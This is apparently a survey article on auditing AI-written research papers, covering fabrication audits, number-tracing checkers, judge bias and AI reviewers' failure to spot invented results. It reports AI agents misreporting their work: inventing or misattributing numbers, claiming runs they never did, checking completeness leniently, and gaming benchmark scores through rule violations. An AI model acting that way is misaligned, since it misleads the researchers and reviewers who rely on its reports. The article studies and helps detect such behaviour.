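| Citation | The cited work exists and agrees with the description of it | Whether the work exists |
| Numerical | A recorded output, such as a log entry or measurement | The paper's main score |
| Methodological | Code that implements the described method | The method section against the code |
| Conclusion | Numerical or methodological claims that lead to it by checkable reasoning | Nothing directly |

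To check scores, the auditors rerun the submitted program with the benchmark's official evaluator. The reported and rerun scores may differ by up to 1%, or by more if the evaluator's results vary. To check references, software searches several academic databases, and a language model examines near matches. A language model also compares the method section with the code several times, allowing for simplified descriptions, and decides by majority vote.

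Audits can also check for rule violations, such as code that contains the answers to known test cases or exploits the scoring formula. These are faults in the work, but the paper may still report the resulting score accurately.

### Results from 75 papers

Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from each of five systems, including their own, ScientistOne. Each system ran three times on each of five optimization problems from computer systems research, such as placing language models on graphics processors or routing data between clouds. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score check covers only 12 papers per system because it excludes one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed.

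| System | Main score reproduced | Rule violations | Nonexistent references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

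Systems that did well on one check could do badly on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but a fifth of its references did not exist and only a third of its method sections matched the code. An AutoResearchClaw paper on transaction scheduling reported a roughly correct score but described a method that its code did not implement. The reported score was 3,311, and reruns averaged 3,214, just outside the permitted difference. The paper described a compact encoding for detecting conflicts and a quick formula for estimating costs. The code had neither, and ran a full simulation at every step.

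AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in largely separate phases. The writing agent sees information about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it fills in the algorithm itself. Meng and colleagues attribute the poor match between the methods described in the system's papers and its code to this separation. Their explanation fits the reconstruction experiments, in which fuller descriptions of the method led to fewer errors.

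A failed score check does not always mean a number was invented. Some AutoResearchClaw programs crashed during the rerun because helper files were missing. In four papers, AI Scientist-v2 had reported a real score from a different stage of its search, which is misattribution. The three false references from AutoResearchClaw came from an error in a list that people had compiled for the system. The list gave a real paper the wrong title, and the system copied the entry into three papers.

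ScientistOne did best or tied for best on every check, but Meng and colleagues wrote the standard, designed the audit and built ScientistOne to satisfy that standard. They also adapted the four competing systems to the test problems. They had to rewrite a large part of the instructions for AI Scientist-v2, and they attribute most of its rule violations to a poor fit between the system and the benchmark. They advise readers to leave AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons on rule violations and on the match between method and code.

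ScientistOne's record on rule violations is also worse than the table suggests. One of its programs rearranged values between the columns of a data table, which raised the score but broke the link between each value and its column. Only one of the judging model's five votes marked this as a violation, so the paper passed. A DeepScientist program that used the same trick received two votes and also passed, while an AI-Researcher program that used it failed. If all three cases had counted as violations, each system would have had one. The trick became more common when ScientistOne could evaluate five times as many versions of each solution, and the share marked for gaming this problem's score rose from about zero to about 70%.

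People checked all the failures reported for scores, rule violations and references. They did not systematically look for missed failures, and they checked only a sample of the judgements on method and code. Gemini 3.1 Pro made those judgements and had also written the papers and programs.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compares two models at finding faulty scientific programs. The model that had written the programs had a detection rate 46.9 percentage points lower than that of a model from another company. The other model also raised more false alarms, and the two may have differed in ability, so the result does not prove that models overlook their own errors. It does make an independent auditor the safer choice.

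### ReAgent and the limits of a successful rerun

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents ReAgent, an audit system that gives separate results for reading a paper's code and running it. ReAgent first records each claim's dataset, settings, metric and reported value, and looks for the matching parts of the code. One agent then plans a test, and a second agent runs it. The second agent may repair a file path or install missing software but may not change the algorithm.

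The researchers started with 188 reports and code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that searches for better-performing AI models. They set aside 92, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. They determined the correct verdict for each of the remaining 96 by hand, using AI to help find possible faults.

Reading the code revealed at least one inconsistency in 28 repositories. In ten, the program differed substantially from the described method. One report, for instance, attributed a lower error to propensity-feature augmentation, but the code used a different technique. Seven repositories had data leakage, only one had hardcoded results, and none had an invented dataset.

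That low count contrasts with FabScore, where hardcoded and simulated values were the leading cause of fabrication. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. Several of the AutoSOTA reports describe improvements to an existing method with an official evaluation program, so the system had less need to build an experiment from scratch. Excluding repositories with unavailable data may also have removed the projects most likely to contain substitute data.

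Reruns reproduced the reported results in 33 of the 96 repositories. Eight of these 33 had an inconsistency between the report and the code, so only 25 passed both tests. A rerun alone would have missed all eight, but ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code. These cases show that code can produce the right numbers with the wrong method. Ding and colleagues point out that when systems generate code from papers, the code may run but still fail to produce the paper's numbers.

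ReAgent also distinguishes a wrong result from a test that could not be completed. One report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but the rerun reached only 30.66. The full process could not run because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent classed the claim as blocked rather than contradicted.

ReAgent is a useful detector but makes many errors. It found 23 of the 28 repositories with inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. Its accuracy on this task was 78%, while approving every repository would have achieved 71%. Its advantage was larger when it judged whether a run supported the reported results, with an accuracy of 91%. It got both verdicts right for 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for Codex, a general coding agent using the same underlying model.

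### What the audits count, and what they cannot detect

The main figures from these studies are in different units. MLR-Bench found invalid data in eight of ten tasks, FabScore classed 21.2% of claims as fabricated, and Shen and colleagues found inconsistencies in 29% of repositories. Each audit also defines fabrication differently.

| Problem | FabScore | Chain-of-Evidence audit | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
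| Result written directly into the code | Experiment fabrication | Failed score check or rule violation | Hardcoded result |
| Number taken from another run | Result fabrication | Failed score check, if it is the main score | Mismatch |
| Method differs from the code | Experiment fabrication, if it affects a reported result | Mismatch only if the algorithm is fundamentally different | Inconsistency if the main steps differ |
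| Nonexistent reference | Not checked | Nonexistent reference | Not checked |
| Leakage of test data | No separate category | Possible rule violation | Data leakage |
| Accurate report of a poor experiment | Verified | Pass | Consistent |

The same paper can therefore receive different verdicts. Suppose a program trains a model with 10 million parameters, but the paper says it has 100 million. Under FabScore's instructions, the results from that model count as fabricated. The Chain-of-Evidence audit might accept the method section, because the paper and the code describe the same algorithm. Both standards are defensible, but a low rate under one cannot show that a system is more reliable than one tested under the other.

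All the audits depend on surviving records, so they can miss selective reporting if a system has deleted its weaker runs. Rerunning an experiment might raise doubts about the reported result, but a small difference could also come from chance. The Chain-of-Evidence audit covers only the main score, and FabScore does not extract claims without numbers, so either could miss an exaggerated conclusion elsewhere in the paper.

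Records can also be false. Dong tested a program that traces every number in a report to its source. The program flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. A language model that read the material flagged 23 of these 25 and gave a sound reason in 21. Automatic comparison therefore reliably detects contradictions between records, but it cannot detect an invented result that a person or an earlier step has copied into all of them.

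Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude flawed assumptions, unsuitable experimental designs and wrong scientific conclusions from what ReAgent assesses. The earlier invented example has such a flaw, because the new text classifier both adds a word filter and trains for longer. A paper could report both accuracies correctly, describe the code exactly and reproduce on every rerun, but readers still couldn't tell whether the word filter had helped, because the longer training might account for the whole improvement.

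## Tracing reported numbers to the run that produced them

A misattributed number exists in the files behind a paper but belongs to something other than what the paper says. To detect one, an auditor needs all of those files and a way to identify each number's source. In October 2026, a benchmark released the complete files for 135 AI-written papers, and a second research group used them to trace individual numbers.

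### Nine agents and 15 open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments run on computers. No reference answers exist, so the scientists also stated the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them.

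Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet, and had no time limit. Whenever it stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds. The task description gave all the grading conditions, including a rule that every number in the paper must be traceable to the logs.

Nine agents wrote a paper on each problem, and an AI judge graded every paper on three conditions:

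- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and its methods and numbers match the code and logs.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied all the required files and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Of the 21 that passed on integrity, GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 (out of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. Only one of the 21, by GPT-6-Astra, was also complete.

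Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into overlapping categories. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

An agent's own checks can miss work that was never done. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then checked for completeness against the script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never taken place. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

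### How the rubric and the judge affect the pass rate

To pass on integrity, a paper must satisfy every item on its integrity rubric, and the rubrics average about 18 items. If an agent satisfied each item 95% of the time and failures were independent, only about 40% of its papers would pass (0.95¹⁸). Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied slightly more of the items than GPT-5.6-Sol (90.4% against 88.7%), but fewer of its papers passed.

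Lee and colleagues also applied a looser rule that requires only 90% of the items. Under this rule, GPT-6-Astra passed on 13 papers and the other two agents on 9 each. The remaining six agents still passed on none. They satisfied only 54% to 67% of the items, so the strict rule does not explain their failure.

The judge, GPT-6-Astra, was also the agent with the best results. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that language models give higher scores to text they recognize as their own. To test the judge, the benchmark's developers asked scientists to comment on anonymous papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 comments about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and with about 80% of the comments on major weaknesses that the rubrics covered. But GPT-6-Astra had written none of these papers, and the developers did not ask the scientists to compare numbers with logs. The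 test therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge favors its own papers or whether its integrity verdicts are accurate.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and rubrics. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, compared with 6 for GPT-6-Astra. The judges disagreed on 8 papers, and Claude passed 7 of those. The average share of failed items per paper was only 5.4 percentage points lower with Claude, but a single item can decide whether a paper passes.

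Repeated grading by the same judge would not have exposed this difference. GPT-6-Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times and gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 124 of them.

Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than the other judge, and the gap in percentage points was largest for agents from its own developer, Anthropic. With Claude as the judge, the share of failed items fell from 16.7% to 8.1% for Anthropic's agents, from 3.5% to 1.3% for OpenAI's agents, and from 27.6% to 23.9% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. This pattern could reflect self-preference, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the two judges ran in different software with different access to files.

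Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. That order has better support than any particular pass rate because it held under a judge from a rival company. Nobody has checked the disputed items by hand, so we don't know which judge would agree more closely with an expert.

### Real values in the wrong place

The benchmark's verdicts apply to whole papers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 of them. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the result files, and could also consult other files.

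| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The files contain the value, but only as a measure of something else, such as another run or metric | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's files. Correcting for how the researchers chose their sample lowers the share to 81%.

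One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score came from the baseline. Another paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, but the value was a standard deviation from a different ablation run. Agents also reported the result of a single seed as an average over several seeds.

Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, so the labels seem fairly consistent. However, a "wrong source" number may not have come from the entry it matched, because the result files contain so many values that matches often occur by chance. When the researchers slightly altered numbers from the papers to create values known to be wrong, 88% of these also matched something in the files.

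An invented number could therefore match an unrelated entry and be labeled "wrong source". One paper reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57. In the files, 1.57 appeared only as a time in seconds, which looks more like coincidence than a copying error. The four-in-five figure may thus overstate misattribution. However, some of the "not found" numbers came from earlier literature and were not invented.

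The split also covers only numerical results. The judge found false accounts of the procedure too, such as papers that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. These count as fabrication under a wider definition such as FabScore's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical integrity failure in this benchmark is misattribution, not invention. Because 68 papers contain false claims of completed work, the evidence supports that conclusion better for individual numbers than for whole papers.

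### A checker that uses context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the source of reported numbers without a language model. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, together with the surrounding words or table headings. It searches only machine-written result files, because a number in the agent's notes or code does not show that an experiment produced it.

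The checker first finds entries that round to the reported value. If the paper gives a value *v* to *d* decimal places, an entry *u* matches when

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For a percentage, the checker also tries 100 × *u*, so 8.04% matches an entry of 0.0804.

It then compares the words around the number with the words that identify the entry, such as column headings and file names. If *C* is the set of words for the claim and *E* is the set for the entry, the score is

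*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator is the number of words that both sets share. The denominator grows with the total number of different words, which lowers the score of entries with long, generic descriptions. Suppose the claim has four words and the entry has seven, with two in common. Together they contain nine different words, so the score is 2 / (3 × 2), or about 0.33. The checker ignores bulk data and requires the highest score among the remaining matches, *S*, to be at least 0.12.

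A file with many similar numbers can produce a high score by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which keep the claim's words but change its value to

*v* + *k* × 10⁻ᵈ, where *k* = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 or ±10

It then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least *S*) / (1 + number of decoys)

The checker certifies the claim only if *p* is at most 0.1. If the real value outscores all ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy scores as high or higher, *p* rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the checker does not certify the claim.

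One paper reported a half-chain entropy, a measure used in quantum physics, of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", had a value of 0.87487, which differs from the reported value by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005. It scored 0.38, and the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, all scored lower, so the checker certified the claim. The annotators also judged it traceable.

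Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a program that converts sensor data into a compact form. The value matched 24 entries, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting, and it scored only 0.11. The checker left the claim "unattributed", meaning that it found the value but could not identify its source. The annotators labelled the claim "wrong source".

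### Precision, coverage and the meaning of "not verified"

The checker certified 85 of the labelled claims, and the annotators judged 78 of these traceable, a precision of 92%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the checker's thresholds before labelling any claims, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. However, the checker certified only 23% of claims. The experiment behind a certified number may also be flawed, because a certificate shows only where the number came from.

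Annotators judged that most of the claims the checker did not certify were also traceable, with 72% traceable in the sample used during development and 57% in a separate sample. Treating "not verified" as "false" would therefore be wrong in most cases.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13, the checker found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions diluted the match. For 18, it scored an unrelated or duplicate entry higher than the correct one. The other six came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

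He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, describe a test that judges whether a research claim holds, does not hold or is inconclusive. Of the 54 claims that they could link fully to evidence, 32 held, 8 did not and 14 were inconclusive. The eight negative verdicts still needed checking, because four came from mistakes in the structured versions of papers that the test had used. Two others exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed.

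Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their checker with a simple search for the value and with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the surrounding text and the three best matches for each number. They used 129 claims that had not been used to tune the methods, of which 94 were traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of all traceable claims found |
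|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Checker and language model both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The simple search is nearly useless for detecting misattribution, since it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The language model was as precise as the checker in this comparison and found far more of the traceable claims. But across all the labelled claims, the language model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7.

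The two methods work best together because the checker can certify the clearest cases and the language model can sort the rest for human review. The checker gives the same answer every time and shows which entry it used. The language model depends on the checker to find possible sources, so its results do not show how well it could search the files alone.

Language models have had mixed results as checkers in other tests. He et al. planted 553 errors in reported tables. Their own program, which applies a fixed rule to each claim, found all of them, while two language-model judges found 342 and 319. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best model's detection rate on a benchmark of errors in policy research rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% in July 2026. That benchmark covers a different field and a wider range of errors, so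 its results may not apply to misattributed numbers.

### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers, which contained 14,577 suitable numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6-Astra average comes from just four papers.

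The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the traceable claims in their labelled sample both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents combined. But that sample deliberately included extra certified claims, and after correcting for this, they estimate that the checker finds only about a third of traceable claims overall. It could not have certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers unless it worked much better on that agent's files. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from clearer labels in the result files rather than more accurate papers.

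Claude Opus 5.5 was unusual in that the official judge gave it high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, even though 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files. The judge's rubric has only about 2.4 items per paper on tracing numbers, so it covers mainly the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent may report those correctly and be less careful with the rest. They read 14 of its uncertified claims and found some traceable values in crowded sentences and others that the agent had calculated during writing and never saved.

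### Different remedies for invention and misattribution

When an agent runs an experiment but reports the wrong value, the correct value may already be in its files. A checker that identifies the source of each number can make the error easy to correct, or stop it before it enters the draft. If the agent invented the result of an experiment it never ran, better records cannot supply the missing evidence, so it must run the experiment or remove the claim.

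The decoy test matters most for invented numbers. Using the context score alone, the checker certified 18.9% of values that were known to be wrong, and adding the test reduced this to 1.3%. On the labelled claims, where most errors appeared to be misattributions, the test did not improve precision and made the checker miss more traceable claims.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend labeling result files descriptively and using software to insert values directly into the paper instead of having agents retype them. They expect these measures to remove most of the misattribution they observed, but they did not test them. Automatic insertion can copy a value accurately and still take it from the wrong run. One agent in the benchmark had not carried out two computationally intensive runs that its task required, so it changed its script to use entries from another method's runs, arguing that the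 results had to be identical.

Several groups have proposed fuller records of where claims come from. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests storing each claim as a separate record linked to the exact value that supports it and the result of any check. If a paper claimed a gain of 4.2 percentage points but the log showed less, a reviewer could find the conflict without reading the agent's whole history. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds similar links from recordings of an agent's session. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps a single program that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model.

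Agents can keep such records on a large scale. In an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. A link makes the source easier to check, but it does not guarantee that the agent chose the right value from the file.

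## Tests of whether reviewers notice unsupported results

Peer reviewers usually receive only the manuscript, without the files needed to trace a number to its source. They can notice from the text that a table contradicts the abstract, that a value is implausible or that an obvious comparison is missing, but an invented result that fits the rest of the paper has no such visible flaw. Invented results can even raise review scores, as invented ablations did for Jr. AI Scientist's drafts. A high score therefore shows that reviewers found a paper convincing, but it is evidence that the paper's claims are supported only if reviewers tend to notice unsupported ones.

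### Fabrications that AI reviewers missed

At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-authored papers, three language models reviewed each complete submission, and human experts also assessed the 79 papers with the highest scores. Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the AI reviews of the 38 papers in which FabScore had found fabrications had raised concerns about the same claims. The reviews missed more than 85% of the fabrications, raising concerns about only 142 of 1,027.

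| Type of fabrication | Number found by FabScore | Share questioned in an AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 13.8% |

The reviewers relied mainly on the text. Of the 49 reviews that raised a relevant concern, 63.3% pointed to contradictions within the paper, and only 4.1% (two reviews) pointed to mismatches between the paper and the code. The rest cited implausible values or a lack of quantitative evidence.

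This explains why reviewers did worst on experiment fabrications, where the paper describes a sensible procedure and the mismatch with what the program did is visible only in the code. The BiCA paper's success rate of 85.5%, for example, looks believable until someone reads the evaluation script. Invented data may be easier to spot in the text. About a fifth of the data fabrications in the full FabScore study involved a wrong or nonexistent dataset name, which a reviewer might recognize.

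The 13.8% figure is approximate. A language model judged whether a review covered a fabrication, and FabScore missed some fabrications that reviewers may have questioned. Fabrications were counted by claim, so a reviewer who rejected a paper over one fatal contradiction got no credit for other invented numbers from the same script. But any concern about a claim counted, even if the reviewer did not suspect that the result was invented.

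AI reviewers also miss some faults that a careful reader could find without access to code. Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers respond to faulty research logic, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the reported results. These faults had no significant effect on the reviews from any of the approaches tested. AI reviewers may notice some contradictions, as the Agents4Science reviews show, but too seldom to change their reviews on average.

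*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that papers with wholly invented results reached simulated acceptance rates of up to 82%. The study's detailed results support this figure rather than the 18% in its conference abstract.

### How much a score depends on the reviewer

Song and colleagues gave the same papers to the AI reviewer from AI Scientist-v2 and to ScholarPeer, a group of reviewing agents that can search the literature. The papers were PaperOrchestra's drafts, drafts from two simpler writing systems, and the original accepted conference papers.

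| Source of the paper | AI Scientist-v2 reviewer, CVPR | AI Scientist-v2 reviewer, ICLR | ScholarPeer, CVPR | ScholarPeer, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 71% | 63% | 86% | 94% |
| PaperOrchestra | 48% | 22% | 84% | 81% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 22% | 11% | 70% | 64% |
| Single call to a language model | 33% | 4% | 71% | 72% |

Changing the reviewer raised PaperOrchestra's acceptance rate from 48% to 84% for CVPR papers and from 22% to 81% for ICLR papers. An acceptance rate of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same reviewer accepts other papers. Both reviewers ranked PaperOrchestra above the other two writing systems, so its ranking is better supported than any single acceptance rate. Their rankings of the other two systems differed on ICLR papers.

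The separate soundness scores are also a poor guide to evidence. For CVPR papers, ScholarPeer gave PaperOrchestra's drafts an average soundness score of 2.91 out of 4 and the originals 2.87. The difference is tiny, but the drafts were reconstructed from the originals, so their evidence could not have been better. The drafts also scored higher for clarity and presentation, which may have influenced their soundness scores.

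Song and colleagues also tested how well language models agree with human judges when choosing between pairs of papers. In 180 comparisons of overall quality, the correlation with the preferences of 11 AI researchers was 0.65 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the quality of literature reviews, the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.09. Because the models chose between pairs of papers, this test does not validate the acceptance rates above.

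The two models agreed with each other much more closely on literature reviews (0.57) than either did with the researchers. Song and colleagues found that the models rewarded a rigid structure, such as an explicit paragraph on a problem, a gap and a solution, while the researchers preferred dense factual writing that flowed naturally. Agreement between two AI judges can come from a shared preference for style, so it is weak evidence that both are right.

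The benefit of revision is also hard to judge from scores alone. PaperOrchestra's simulated acceptance rates rose by 19 and 22 percentage points, but they came from AgentReview, the same AI reviewer whose scores had determined which revisions to keep, so an increase was very likely. In separate comparisons by language models, the revised drafts won about 80% of the time and never lost, so the presentation probably did improve, although the evidence behind the papers stayed the same.

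In a test on papers with known conference decisions, another AI reviewer barely distinguished good papers from weak ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had given the accepted papers an average of 6.54 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.02. The AI reviewer's averages were 5.59 and 5.34. When the researchers interpreted its comments as accept or reject decisions, it accepted 76% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those the conference had rejected.

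### Reviewing the same research with its code and logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published in September 2025, examined two research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four faults that are easy to miss in a finished paper. The researchers invented a task that the systems could not have seen in their training data. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, and the systems had to build a program that could learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences.

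- **Choosing easy benchmarks:** The systems could choose from 20 datasets of different difficulty. When the instructions included the best earlier score on each, the easiest group made up 47.1% of AI Scientist-v2's choices, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty.
- **Data leakage:** The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that followed the rules should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data for training. But AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after using only part of the supplied data or creating a new dataset. The papers did not always disclose such changes.
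- **Misuse of metrics:** Neither system showed signs of picking the metric with the most flattering result. Their choices did depend on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics.
- **Selection by test results:** Each system chose the best of five experiments. The researchers then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, up from none before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

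The researchers then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. For each fault, the model judged 200 cases, half of which contained the fault. The instructions named the fault and explained how to recognize it, which is more help than an ordinary reviewer gets.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
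| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as random guessing. With the logs and code, it found more faults and raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy improved for all four faults, with the smallest gain for the choice of benchmarks (57.5% to 72.5%). *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from the same research, 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the additional files.

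Data leakage and misuse of metrics were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers added these faults by hand and, for leakage, changed the logs to match. Added faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Even with full access, the model wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects, so a person would still have to check its findings.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with complete papers. They had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, then compared the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores with those of reviewers who could also read the code and logs. The researchers themselves checked each paper for conflicts with its result files.

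| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Change when reviewers had the files | Papers that conflicted with their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% |

When the AI reviewer saw only the manuscripts, it scored Claude Code well above Codex, although Claude Code's papers conflicted with their files about six times as often. When the files were included in the review, the two agents scored almost the same, at about 4.6 and 4.5. The two sets of scores came from different reviewing systems, so stricter reviewing may explain some of the general fall in scores. It would not easily explain why the score for Codex, whose papers matched their files best, fell only half as much as the others.

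### Detecting invented tables from the text alone

Many papers come without code or logs. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) tested whether invented results can be detected from the numbers in a paper's tables. Its dataset contains 1,012 recent human-written papers on natural language processing and 976 papers on similar topics that GPT-4o wrote with invented results.

Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how hard a piece of text is for a language model to predict. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

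PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. The detector calculates perplexity once for the table's headings and labels, with the numbers hidden, and once for the digits alone. If *d* is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the labels, the mismatch score is

sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|)

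A high score means the numbers are unusual for a table with such ordinary labels. Language models can copy the layout of a results table quite easily, but have more trouble imitating the irregular numbers of real experiments. The detector also looks for simpler signs. Invented tables repeat values more often, have more columns that steadily rise or fall, and tend to use fewer decimal places. A standard classifier combines these measurements, using the median across a paper's tables.

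Huang and colleagues tested the method on 197 papers by GPT-5.2 and 203 by people to see whether it works on papers from a newer model. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of human-written papers.

| | Papers by GPT-4o | Papers by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (AUROC) | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Invented papers detected | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Human papers wrongly flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

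AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invented paper gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human one, with 0.5 being chance. The detector missed nearly four fifths of GPT-5.2's papers at this setting, despite an AUROC of 0.883. In a separate test, three doctoral students judged 50 tables without the surrounding text and reached about 0.66.

The detector's usefulness also depends on how common papers with invented results are. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 50 have invented results from a model like GPT-5.2. The detector would find about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 51 others, so only around one in six flagged papers would have invented results. Huang and colleagues recommend using it only to choose which papers people should check, and warn against treating its results as proof of misconduct.

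The test also compared invented AI papers with real human ones, and included no AI-written papers with real experimental results. It therefore cannot show whether the detector would distinguish a careful manuscript pipeline from one that fabricates. The detector would probably miss misattributed numbers, because they come from real measurements. It might also miss a single invented ablation in an otherwise genuine paper, because the median across tables can hide one suspicious table.

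### The case for AI review and for submitting code

AI reviewers can still help improve a paper. Their comments helped PaperOrchestra produce drafts that other models preferred. They can also point out missing ablations or comparisons, which is useful if someone can run the missing experiment.

AI reviewers can also cover more papers than human reviewers. They assessed every complete submission to Agents4Science, whereas human experts saw fewer than a third. Human reviewers can also miss fabricated references. The organizers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found nonexistent references in over 100 papers that had already been accepted. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes how agents prepared audit files for 50 papers, linking claims to code, calculations and reruns. People can inspect these files more easily than an unexplained score.

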